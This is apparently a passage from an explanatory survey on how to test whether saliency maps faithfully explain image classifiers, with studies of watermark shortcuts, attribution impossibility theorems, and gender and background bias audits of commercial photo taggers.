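Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ pixels have been altered, $L$ is the total number of pixels altered, and the angle brackets mean the average over all images. A good map scores high when the highest-ranked pixels are altered first and low when the lowest-ranked pixels are altered first.

The best method depended on which pixels were replaced first and what colour replaced them. When the highest-ranked pixels were replaced first, the gradient multiplied by the input beat the other methods if the replacement was the average colour, and SHAP beat them if it was a random colour. SHAP estimates each pixel's average effect over many combinations of the others. When the lowest-ranked pixels were replaced first, the edge filter was among the best and the gradient multiplied by the input came last.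 An edge filter ranks large areas of flat colour lowest, and replacing those with the average colour removes little information, so the filter can do well without using any information about the network.

The ranking also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every image and 0 if the orders are random. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable, and the highest they found was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge filter. A method that scores well on average can therefore produce a bad map for a particular photo. The deletion score also correlated weakly, between 0.00 and 0.34, with another measure that alters one pixel at a time. The study used a single small network, and Tomsett and colleagues claim only that it proves such scores can be unreliable.

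Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, checked the scores against known answers. They placed circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so only the shape could reveal the class. The networks classified about 99 percent of the test images correctly. They then made maps with ten methods on four networks. A good score should be high for maps that match the shapes.

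Average Drop, a widely used score, agreed least with the known answers. It multiplies the image by the map, which darkens the areas where the map has low values, and measures how far the probability falls. A map that is bright everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score. A later score, ADCC, adds a penalty for large bright areas and a check that the map stays similar when the method runs again on the darkened image. On 1,000 ImageNet photos, a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels still scored about as well as real maps on both measures.

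A score called ROAD was less prone to misleading results. It compares the effects of removing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels, and blends the gaps into their surroundings so that the image looks less strange. Domeniconi and colleagues replaced Average Drop with ROAD in the combined score and called the result ARCC. ARCC agreed best with the known answers on the shapes and did about as well as ROAD on a set of artificial birds.

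ROAD uses only the order of the pixels, ranked by their values in the map. The researchers raised every value of one map to the power of 1/8, which made faint areas much brighter and would have made the map look very different to a person. Its ROAD score stayed at 0.71, while its ARCC score fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

The known answers cover the whole shape, but a network might recognise a triangle from just one corner. An accurate map would then score poorly. This is a milder form of the bounding box's ambiguity, because the known answers at least exclude the background.

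### Better localisation without better faithfulness

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (October 2026), Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues found that training can move maps onto the right object without making them more faithful. They used 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, each scan showing one of three types of tumour. Radiologists had outlined the tumours, but the researchers did not use the outlines in training. They trained one network in the ordinary way and another with an extra loss that penalised differences between the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped scan and the original scan's map, flipped or cropped the same way.

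| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tumour type | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Energy inside the outline | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both measures of overlap improved. Insertion improved, deletion got worse, and removing whole regions gave the same result for both networks. The insertion and deletion scores varied by about 0.07 between the five groups of patients, so the safest conclusion is that the study detected no change in faithfulness. The gain in the pointing game was about twice the variation between groups. These results come from one dataset, one type of network and one random seed.

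The scans of pituitary tumours illustrate the grading ambiguity. Both networks recognised about 94 or 95 percent of these tumours, yet the peak of the map fell inside the tumour's outline in only 7 percent of scans with ordinary training and 13 percent with consistency training. The maps may be poor, but an accurate map would also miss the tumour if the network used other cues. Earlier research had found that such cues, including which slice of the brain someone chose to include, can predict the tumour type in this dataset.

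The saliency maps of the July 2026 AI-image detectors showed a similar split between overlap and faithfulness. This split is a reason for caution about training losses that move a tagger's maps onto skateboards or into boxes, unless the tagger's predictions also change.

### Watermarks that mattered and watermarks that didn't

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues retested the explanation behind the copyright notice in the horse pictures in *Feature salience* (February 2026). They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 photos of each. In one version of the training photos, 80 percent of the dog photos and 20 percent of the cat photos were partly covered by a translucent watermark. In another, the watermark was on half of the dog photos and half of the cat photos, so it gave no information about the animal. A third version had no watermarks.

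The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUC fell from 92 percent to 79 percent when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks trained with uninformative watermarks stayed at about 89 percent on every test set.

Clark and colleagues made maps with five methods, including integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation with the settings from the horse study. They divided each map's average value in the watermark's area by its average over the whole photo. For all three kinds of network, this ratio was about 1 on photos without the watermark and about 2 on photos with it. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2 to 3 percent.

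The way the computer stores brightness affected the maps. Clark and colleagues retrained the networks with dark pixels as high numbers and bright pixels as low ones, which doesn't change how the pictures look. The networks performed much as before, but three of the five methods now mostly assigned less value to the watermarked area than to the same area without a watermark.

Some of the value the maps place on harmless watermarks may be accurate. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when they were present, with AUC falling from 89.8 percent on clean photos to 87.1 percent when half the photos had one. A network trained with uninformative watermarks may also need to detect them to ignore them, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge. Neither point explains why the networks with the shortcut had nearly the same maps, even though they depended on the watermark far more.

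The study's five methods did not include Grad-CAM or occlusion, and because it took absolute values, it couldn't detect a difference in direction. The study also does not undermine part of the evidence in the horse case, since pasting the notice onto a car had changed that classifier's answer.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some methods cannot reliably answer the question in this section's title without further knowledge of the model. The theorem applies to methods with two properties. A method is complete if the values $\Phi_j$ of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output on this image and its average output on some baseline, such as a black image:

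$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X)$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model adds up functions of single features, the score the method gives each feature depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

A saliency value that satisfies completeness may not show how much the score changes when a feature changes slightly. Suppose a model's only feature is the brightness of a watermark, from 0 to 1. The brightness is 0.8 in this photo and 0 in the baseline, so completeness forces the feature's value to be $f(0.8) - f(0)$. One tagger gives "horse" a score of 3 at every brightness between 0.7 and 0.9, and a score of 1 at 0. A second tagger gives the same scores at 0.8 and 0, but its score climbs steeply between 0.7 and 0.9. The watermark gets a value of 2 for both taggers, though only the second tagger's score changes when the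 watermark becomes slightly brighter or darker. A third tagger's score could be just as steep near 0.8 but equal 3 at both 0 and 0.8, which would give the watermark a value of zero.

The theorem generalises this. A researcher wants to use a feature's value to decide which of two behaviours the model has near the photo, for example ignoring the watermark or reacting to it. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed chance of recognising a model that reacts, and specificity the guaranteed chance of clearing one that doesn't. For every possible decision rule,

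$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip correctly classifies, on average, half of the models that react and half of those that don't. A rule guaranteed to correctly classify 90 percent of the models that react can't be guaranteed to do so for more than 10 percent of those that don't.

The proof has three conditions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value. The baseline must include values outside the range the researcher is asking about, as a black image usually does. The family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the photo with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

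These guarantees cover the worst model in the family, so the theorem doesn't imply that every trained tagger has a misleading map. The usual methods are right for a linear model. Plain gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion are not complete in general, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is a perfect test for one narrow property, whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature.

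They also tested trained networks on eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing at whether the output was sensitive to a feature and in which direction it moved. On simple tables of data, gradients could do better. On images, every method was close to guessing, but the features there were single pixels. Asking whether a tagger relies on one pixel is harder, and less useful, than asking whether it relies on a snowboard. (The theorem itself extends to groups of features.)

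*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features usually occur together, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means roughly that it always puts one feature above the other. Suppose two equally accurate taggers have learned "man" from photos where helmets and boards nearly always appear together, but one relies more on the helmet and the other on the board. A ranking that is faithful to each tagger has to change between them, so it isn't stable. Using the same ranking for both means either misdescribing one tagger or declaring a tie. So even an accurate map may no longer hold after the company retrains its tagger on the same photos.

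### When maps have exposed a shortcut

Saliency maps have nevertheless revealed shortcuts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) investigated when the maps can do this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photos of dogs, but only in images of one particular class. The cues were a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. A network counted as having the shortcut if adding the cue switched its answer to that class more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10 percent of the time.

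They then made maps of images with the tag and compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. The table gives the similarity on the SSIM scale, where identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Method | Hands, shortcut | Hands, normal | Dogs, shortcut | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
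| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image. The maps resembled the ideal map both for networks with the shortcut and for normal networks, which ignored the tag. For dogs, the normal network's gradient maps were slightly closer to the ideal map than those of the network with the shortcut. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the checks in 2018, came closest to the ideal map when the network had the shortcut, but it was also the most likely to indicate a shortcut when there was none.

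None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there. The maps also helped little on images without the planted cue, because they couldn't highlight a tag that wasn't in the picture, though they did differ somewhat between the two kinds of network.

In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The median was 2 only among participants who had been warned and used TCAV, which measures a network's reliance on concepts the user names.

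*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) contests the negative result. It proposes another way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown cues and argues that some explanations may be effective.

In each of the successes, the cue was visible and had a definite location, like the hospital tag or the espresso in the paired photos. The map was made for an image containing the cue and for the class associated with that cue. In the X-ray study, the researchers also knew what to look for.

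Suspecting the cue beforehand is not always necessary. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the blue borders on aeroplane photos without suspecting them, because they had maps of many such photos to sort. Nobody in the 2022 study had that advantage when the maps came only from images without the tag. In both cases, a bright spot was only a reason to suspect the cue, and confirming the shortcut required changing the image.

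## Can a tagger's reasons be read off a map?

A saliency map can reveal only part of a tagger's reasons. Suppose an accurate map shows that the tag "woman" depends on the mouth of the person in the photo. The tagger might have used her lipstick, the shape of her lips or her smile, which all occupy the same pixels. To separate them, a researcher needs to run an intervention test, changing one aspect of the image and checking whether the tag or its score changes.

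Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a photo of a Siberian husky, where the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Rudin accepts that a map can show which parts of an image a classifier doesn't use, but argues that it gives no information about what the classifier does with the rest. When a paper prints only the map for the correct label, readers can't see that the map for an absurd label would look just as convincing. Grad-CAM and similar methods often produce different maps for different tags, which weakens Rudin's example. The argument still holds, because even a map specific to "husky" doesn't show whether the fur or the shape of the ears mattered.

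A sharper map wouldn't show which feature of a region a tagger relies on. For example, two taggers could each give "woman" a score of 3.0, of which 2.5 comes from the mouth. The smile contributes 0.2 in both, but the first tagger gets 2.0 from lipstick and 0.3 from lip shape, while the second gets 0.3 from lipstick and 2.0 from lip shape. Their maps are identical. A deletion test can't distinguish them either, because blanking out the mouth removes all three features at once. Removing only the lipstick would distinguish them, lowering the first tagger's score to 1.0 and the second's to 2.7.

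### Skin tone, hair and make-up

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tested IBM's Watson, a commercial classifier that labelled faces female or male, on 1,204 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Watson correctly labelled 82.5 percent of darker-skinned women, 98.5 percent of lighter-skinned women, 99.3 percent of darker-skinned men and 99.5 percent of lighter-skinned men. The groups also differed in hairstyle, facial structure and cosmetics, so skin tone was the obvious explanation for the gap but not the only possible one.

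The researchers therefore changed only the skin tone of each face. They had found that skin in these portraits varied almost entirely in brightness, so they adjusted only brightness. One method shifted it by a fixed amount. A slower method matched the whole range of brightness values to another person's skin and gave more natural-looking results. Watson returned a score between 0 and 1, and scores above 0.5 meant "male". Lightening the skin of darker-skinned women moved the score by no more than 0.1 in 87 percent of portraits with the first method and 77 percent with the second. Darkening the skin of lighter-skinned women had even less effect.

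Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect, which is fair for a typical portrait but slightly too strong for the errors. Watson misclassified between 33 and 37 of the 212 darker-skinned women (the paper's figures differ slightly). Lightening their skin in the images with the more natural method corrected 9 of these errors, or about a quarter. Skin tone probably played some part, but far too small a part to explain a gap of 16 percentage points.

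Hair length was the next possible explanation, because 29 of 33 misclassified women had short hair. Watson's accuracy for darker-skinned women was 75 percent with short hair and 92 percent with long hair. For lighter-skinned women, it was 90 percent with short hair and 99.5 percent with long hair. Errors were evidently more common with short hair, but Watson was less accurate for darker-skinned women at either length.

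The researchers cropped the hair out of the portraits because changing a hairstyle convincingly was too difficult at the time. Watson's gender service couldn't be restricted to such crops, so they trained new classifiers on the cropped portraits. One, which used facial features from another Watson service, was right for 66 percent of darker-skinned women and 81 percent of lighter-skinned women. Another, built on a different network, reached 82 and 98 percent. The gap can therefore arise without any hair in the picture. It remains unknown whether Watson's gender service used hair, because these were different classifiers.

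Finally, they looked for the smallest part of a face that would be enough for the classification. Their method, called contrastive explanation, searches for a set of pixel values $\Delta$ taken from the portrait $X$ that minimises

$$c\, f_\kappa(X,\Delta) + \beta \lVert\Delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is high unless $\Delta$ alone receives the same label as the whole portrait. The other two terms penalise keeping more of the face than necessary, and $c$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms. For "female", the remaining pixels mostly showed the lips, eyes and cheeks, and the lips looked pink or red. For "male", they showed the nose and forehead.

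Watson was a closed system, so Muthukumar and colleagues ran this search on a small network they had trained on photos of celebrities. This substitute was right for only 70.5 percent of darker-skinned women. The findings about lips, eyes and cheeks are therefore evidence about the substitute, and about Watson only if the two learned similar things.

The result also leaves open why the lips mattered. Muthukumar and colleagues suggest make-up, which celebrities wear heavily in photographs, and anatomy, since the average shape of lips and cheekbones differs between women of European and African descent. Both explanations fit the same highlighted pixels. Editing the lipstick out of the portraits would have helped choose between them, but the study didn't include that test.

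### From the corners of the eyes to a make-up test

In *Canonical Saliency Maps*, John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021) followed up a saliency map with a test involving make-up. They made occlusion maps of faces and used a three-dimensional face model to transfer each value to the corresponding point on a standard face, so they could average the maps of many people in different poses. A pattern was visible with 100 photos and barely changed after 1,000.

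The average map for a network trained to classify gender in celebrity photos was brightest at the corners of the eyes. John and colleagues had expected it to be brightest at the mouth, jaw and cheeks, where facial hair and bone structure would provide evidence. They guessed that the network had learned to use eye make-up, and collected a few pictures of people with and without it. The network's confidence in "male" fell in every picture of a man wearing eye make-up, sometimes far enough to change the label. Its confidence in "female" fell less for women without make-up.

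This is a sensible way to use a map, to form a guess that the researcher then tests. But the test was weak, because it used only a handful of pictures from the internet, and photos of people in make-up may also differ in lighting or expression. A better test would add eyeliner digitally to several hundred portraits and compare the effect with that of an equally dark mark elsewhere on the face. If only the eyeliner lowered the score for "male", the explanation would be much better supported.

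### Tags and evidence without one location

John and colleagues' average map for age was bright in many parts of the face, and they suggest that wrinkles, the tightness of the skin and a receding hairline all contribute. When evidence is spread out, covering one patch has little effect on the score. If ten areas each contribute 0.3 to a total score of 3.0, an occlusion map shows ten equally faint spots. A more informative test changes one kind of evidence everywhere at once, for example by smoothing all the wrinkles while leaving the hairline alone.

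Some evidence has no specific location in the photo. Average colour carries some information about gender in everyday photo collections, and one detector of AI-generated images learned to recognise file formats. Researchers can test for such cues by shifting the colours of the whole photo or saving it in another format.

A tag can also depend on something that isn't in the picture. For example, "alone" is right when a photo contains one person and nobody else. A map for this tag might highlight the person or an empty street around them, and neither would make the reason clear. Adding a second person to the photo and checking whether the tag changes is a more direct test.

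Abstract tags such as "athlete" are harder to test because there is no obvious thing to add or remove in the image. A researcher has to list the possible reasons for the tag, such as clothing, build, pose and skin tone, and vary them separately, so any reason left off the list goes untested.

### Two features in one place

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when two features of a vision model respond to the same spot. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite the model's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers usually work out what a feature represents by looking at the photos and regions where it is most active. In photos of birds, Gu and colleagues found features that were most active in nearly identical regions but encoded different things, such as whether a pattern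 was present and how dense it was.

Their method changes the strength of one feature and converts the result back into a picture. For a patch of the image whose internal numbers are $h$, the edited numbers are

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k w_k$$

where $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ in that patch and $w_k$ is the direction that represents the feature. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles it. A decoder then draws the edited image, and a viewer can see whether the pattern disappears or only becomes sparser.

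To measure how well different kinds of evidence explain a feature, they gave the evidence to GPT-5.6-Terra, a multimodal model from OpenAI, and had it predict which of two new photos would activate the feature more. Random guessing would be right half the time. For bird photos and DINOv3 features, the model was right 66.3 percent of the time when the evidence was photos that strongly activated the feature, with the active regions highlighted. Adding photos that weakly activated the feature raised this to 73.0 percent, and also adding the edited images raised it to 74.8 percent.

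Location was evidently a weak guide to meaning. Most of the improvement came from contrasting examples. The edited images added less, and on everyday photos from ImageNet they lowered accuracy from 76.9 to 76.2 percent. Gu and colleagues' method may be most useful for fine distinctions, such as between similar birds.

Knowing what a feature represents doesn't establish that the model relied on it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports two tests on a network that identifies types of aircraft. Blurring the regions where selected features were active reduced the evidence for the network's answer more than blurring random regions did. Suppressing the features themselves had a much smaller effect and didn't change the answer. Blurring presumably had the larger effect because other features were active in those regions too. Someone who explained the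 answer by the selected feature would therefore have identified a region that mattered, but might have been wrong about the reason.

### Erasing a concept

Researchers can also remove a named concept from a model's internal numbers and check whether the label changes. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, do this with CLIP, whose text network can turn a word such as "harbour" into a direction. They translate the classifier's numbers into CLIP's, erase the concept and translate the result back. In the simplest case, with a single concept whose direction $c$ has length 1, erasure subtracts the part of the image's numbers $z$ that lies along it:

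$$r = z - (c \cdot z)\,c$$

If $z$ is $(3, 4)$ and "harbour" is the direction $(1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. With many concepts, the calculation has to allow for overlaps between their directions.

Canizales and colleagues look for two kinds of explanation: a smallest set of concepts that preserves the label when every other concept is erased, and a smallest set whose removal changes the label. "Harbour" alone was enough to preserve the label for some photos that a classifier correctly labelled "ship", and "forest" was enough for some photos of deer. A saliency map could have suggested this by highlighting the water or the trees, but erasing the other concepts also shows that the remaining one was sufficient.

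Such results call for caution, partly because one photo can have many explanations. One search method found an average of 548 sufficient sets for each correctly labelled car. The concepts come from lists of 150 to 300 words, so the search can't find a reason that isn't on the list. CLIP's direction for "harbour" probably overlaps with its direction for "ship", because pictures of harbours usually contain ships. Preserving "harbour" may therefore preserve some of "ship". Canizales and colleagues note that erasing one concept can change the strength of others in practice.

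Other methods from 2026 keep the heatmap but divide it by concept. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) gives each named concept, such as "pointy ears", its own heatmap. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) find the concepts automatically and map where each one appears and how it contributes to the prediction. Such maps show what the classifier responds to as well as where, provided that the concept's name fits. A map called "pointy ears" could still partly reflect fur.

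### New backgrounds for closed taggers

Tests that use a tagger's internal numbers can't be run on a closed service, but anyone can send it an edited photo. In *To "See" is to Stereotype*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2020) used the 597 portraits from their group's earlier audit. They cut out each person and pasted them onto eight backgrounds, making 4,776 new images. Four backgrounds showed places stereotyped as feminine: a wedding dress shop, a nursery, a home kitchen and a kindergarten classroom. The other four showed a mechanic's garage, a professional kitchen, a sports bar and a university classroom.

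They sent every image to taggers from Amazon, Clarifai, Imagga, IBM and Microsoft. They counted a tagger as having labelled the person a woman if its tags for the image included more feminine than masculine words, and a man if they included more masculine than feminine words. The portraits show 307 women and 290 men. The table gives the counts for the two services that most consistently recognised both backgrounds and gender.

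| Background | Clarifai: woman | Clarifai: man | Clarifai: neither | Amazon: woman | Amazon: man | Amazon: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 359 | 110 | 329 | 67 | 201 |
| Wedding dress shop | 370 | 115 | 112 | 9 | 46 | 542 |
| Nursery | 217 | 325 | 55 | 40 | 148 | 409 |
| Mechanic's garage | 17 | 404 | 176 | 0 | 208 | 389 |
| Sports bar | 250 | 307 | 40 | 31 | 43 | 523 |

Going by Barlas and colleagues' accuracy scores, Clarifai labelled 128 of the 307 women as women when there was no background, about 298 when the background was the wedding shop, and only about 16 when it was the garage. With the wedding shop, it also labelled about 72 men as women. The people, their poses and their grey T-shirts were the same each time, so even without a saliency map, we can tell that the new backgrounds must have caused the changes.

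It is less clear whether stereotypes explain the changes. Crowdworkers had rated the sports bar as fairly masculine, yet the number of people Clarifai labelled as women was almost twice as high there as with no background, and higher than in the nursery. Something else about the picture, perhaps its colours, must have mattered. The study used only one picture of each kind of place, which Barlas and colleagues list as a limitation.

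Another difficulty is that the services return a limited number of tags, so tags for a wedding dress or a shop can take the place of tags for the person. Amazon's feminine tags fell from 329 to 9 in the wedding shop, but almost everyone there lost their gendered tags altogether. A switch from "woman" to "man" is better evidence of influence than a missing tag, and a change in confidence is better still.

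Clarifai's output was also the most consistent with human stereotyping, and it was better than Amazon's at recognising gender when the images of people had backgrounds. Barlas and colleagues see a trade-off, since a tagger that uses stereotyped settings as evidence can be right more often but treat people worse when they appear in unexpected places.

### The map and the background test together

With an open tagger, a researcher can make a saliency map of an image, then change the background and see whether the tag changes. The map may highlight the person or another part of the image, and the tag may or may not change. All four combinations are possible with a tagger that adds the contributions of the person and the background and applies "man" whenever the total is above zero.

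| Map for the original photo | Tag with new background | Person | Old background | New background | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the person | Unchanged | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| On the person | Changed | 3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | −1 |
| Off the person | Unchanged | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Off the person | Changed | −1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

If the saliency map highlights the person and the tag stays the same when the background is replaced, together these results suggest that the tagger relied on the person. This conclusion applies only to the backgrounds tested, and it leaves open whether the face, hair or clothes mattered. The natural next test is to edit each of those separately.

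A saliency map that highlights the person and a tag that changes when the background is replaced can both be correct. The old background contributed little, while the new one, a wedding shop, provided strong evidence against "man". A map of the original photo can't show how the tagger would respond to a background that isn't in it. Together, these results support the conclusion that the background can override the person.

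A map that highlights the area outside the person can be accurate even if the tag stays the same when the person is pasted into a new scene. In the example, the old background contributed three quarters of the score, so replacing it lowered the score from 4 to 1. The tag stayed because the person alone was just enough for it. Comparing scores as well as tags therefore helps show the background's influence. A tag may also stay the same because the researcher cut out the snowboard along with its rider and pasted the evidence into the new scene.

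The best evidence of contextual bias is a saliency map that highlights areas outside the person, together with a tag that changes when the background is replaced. The numbers in the last row could describe a woman on a snowboard. Her appearance lowers the score for "man", but the original background raises it by more. Before concluding that the snow is responsible, a researcher should try several new backgrounds and also paste her back into the original scene, in case the tagger was responding to the cut edges.

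Changing the background complements the check that covers the person and keeps the surroundings. It also avoids a weakness of the bias ratio, which compares different photos and so also reflects any other differences between them.

### Who decides what a tag should rest on?

These tests can show that a tagger used the background, but someone still has to decide whether it should have. If the tag in the last row had been "snowboard", reliance on the snow might have been acceptable. Katzman and colleagues point out that people using either perturbation tests or saliency maps start from a belief that certain aspects of an image should not affect certain tags. Their example is that a person's face should not affect which occupation a system tags them with.

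People disagree about gender tags even when the tagger relies on the person's appearance. Burns and colleagues wanted gendered words to be based on appearance. Google removed all gender tags from its service in February 2020, on the grounds that appearance doesn't reveal a person's gender. By Google's standard, a "man" tag is unacceptable whether its saliency map highlights the person or a snowboard. Katzman and colleagues add that any system with such tags necessarily ties visual characteristics to social groups.

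The intended use also matters. According to Katzman and colleagues, developers of a tagger for social media might remove certain tags to avoid stereotyping people, while developers of a tagger for blind users might keep them, because leaving a group out of the description could be worse than sometimes getting it wrong. The people in the photos are also affected, since taggers label them without their consent.

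In *Gender Slopes*, Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) tested the belief about faces and occupations on services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. They collected photos of people in 129 occupations and used a neural network to make each face gradually more feminine or more masculine. They edited only the facial skin, left the hair and background unchanged, and kept age and smiling as constant as they could.

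The edits ran on a scale from −2 to 2, with gender-neutral faces at 0. For each tag, the researchers counted the photos that received it at each step, divided each count by the count for the gender-neutral faces, and fitted a straight line. Clarifai's slope for "secretary" was 0.27 in the feminine direction, so making the faces one unit more feminine, a quarter of the range, increased the number of photos with that tag by about 27 percent of the neutral count. Google's slope for "nurse" was 0.07 in the same direction, and IBM's for "scientist" was 0.25 in the masculine direction. Changes in apparent race generally had less effect.

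These results show that the face influenced occupation tags, which a bright spot over the face on a saliency map could only suggest. They don't show which aspect of the face mattered, because the network that made the edits was trained on celebrity photos, and its feminine faces may also have had more make-up.

Katzman and colleagues conclude that no single measurement is definitive, because each reveals different aspects of a harm. They recommend using many measurements and interpreting each according to what it can reveal. They cite the study by Muthukumar and colleagues as an example of both perturbation and saliency maps. Joo and Kärkkäinen's test edits faces, so it can't show whether long hair or a desk also raises Clarifai's score for "secretary". Testing that would require editing hair and backgrounds too.
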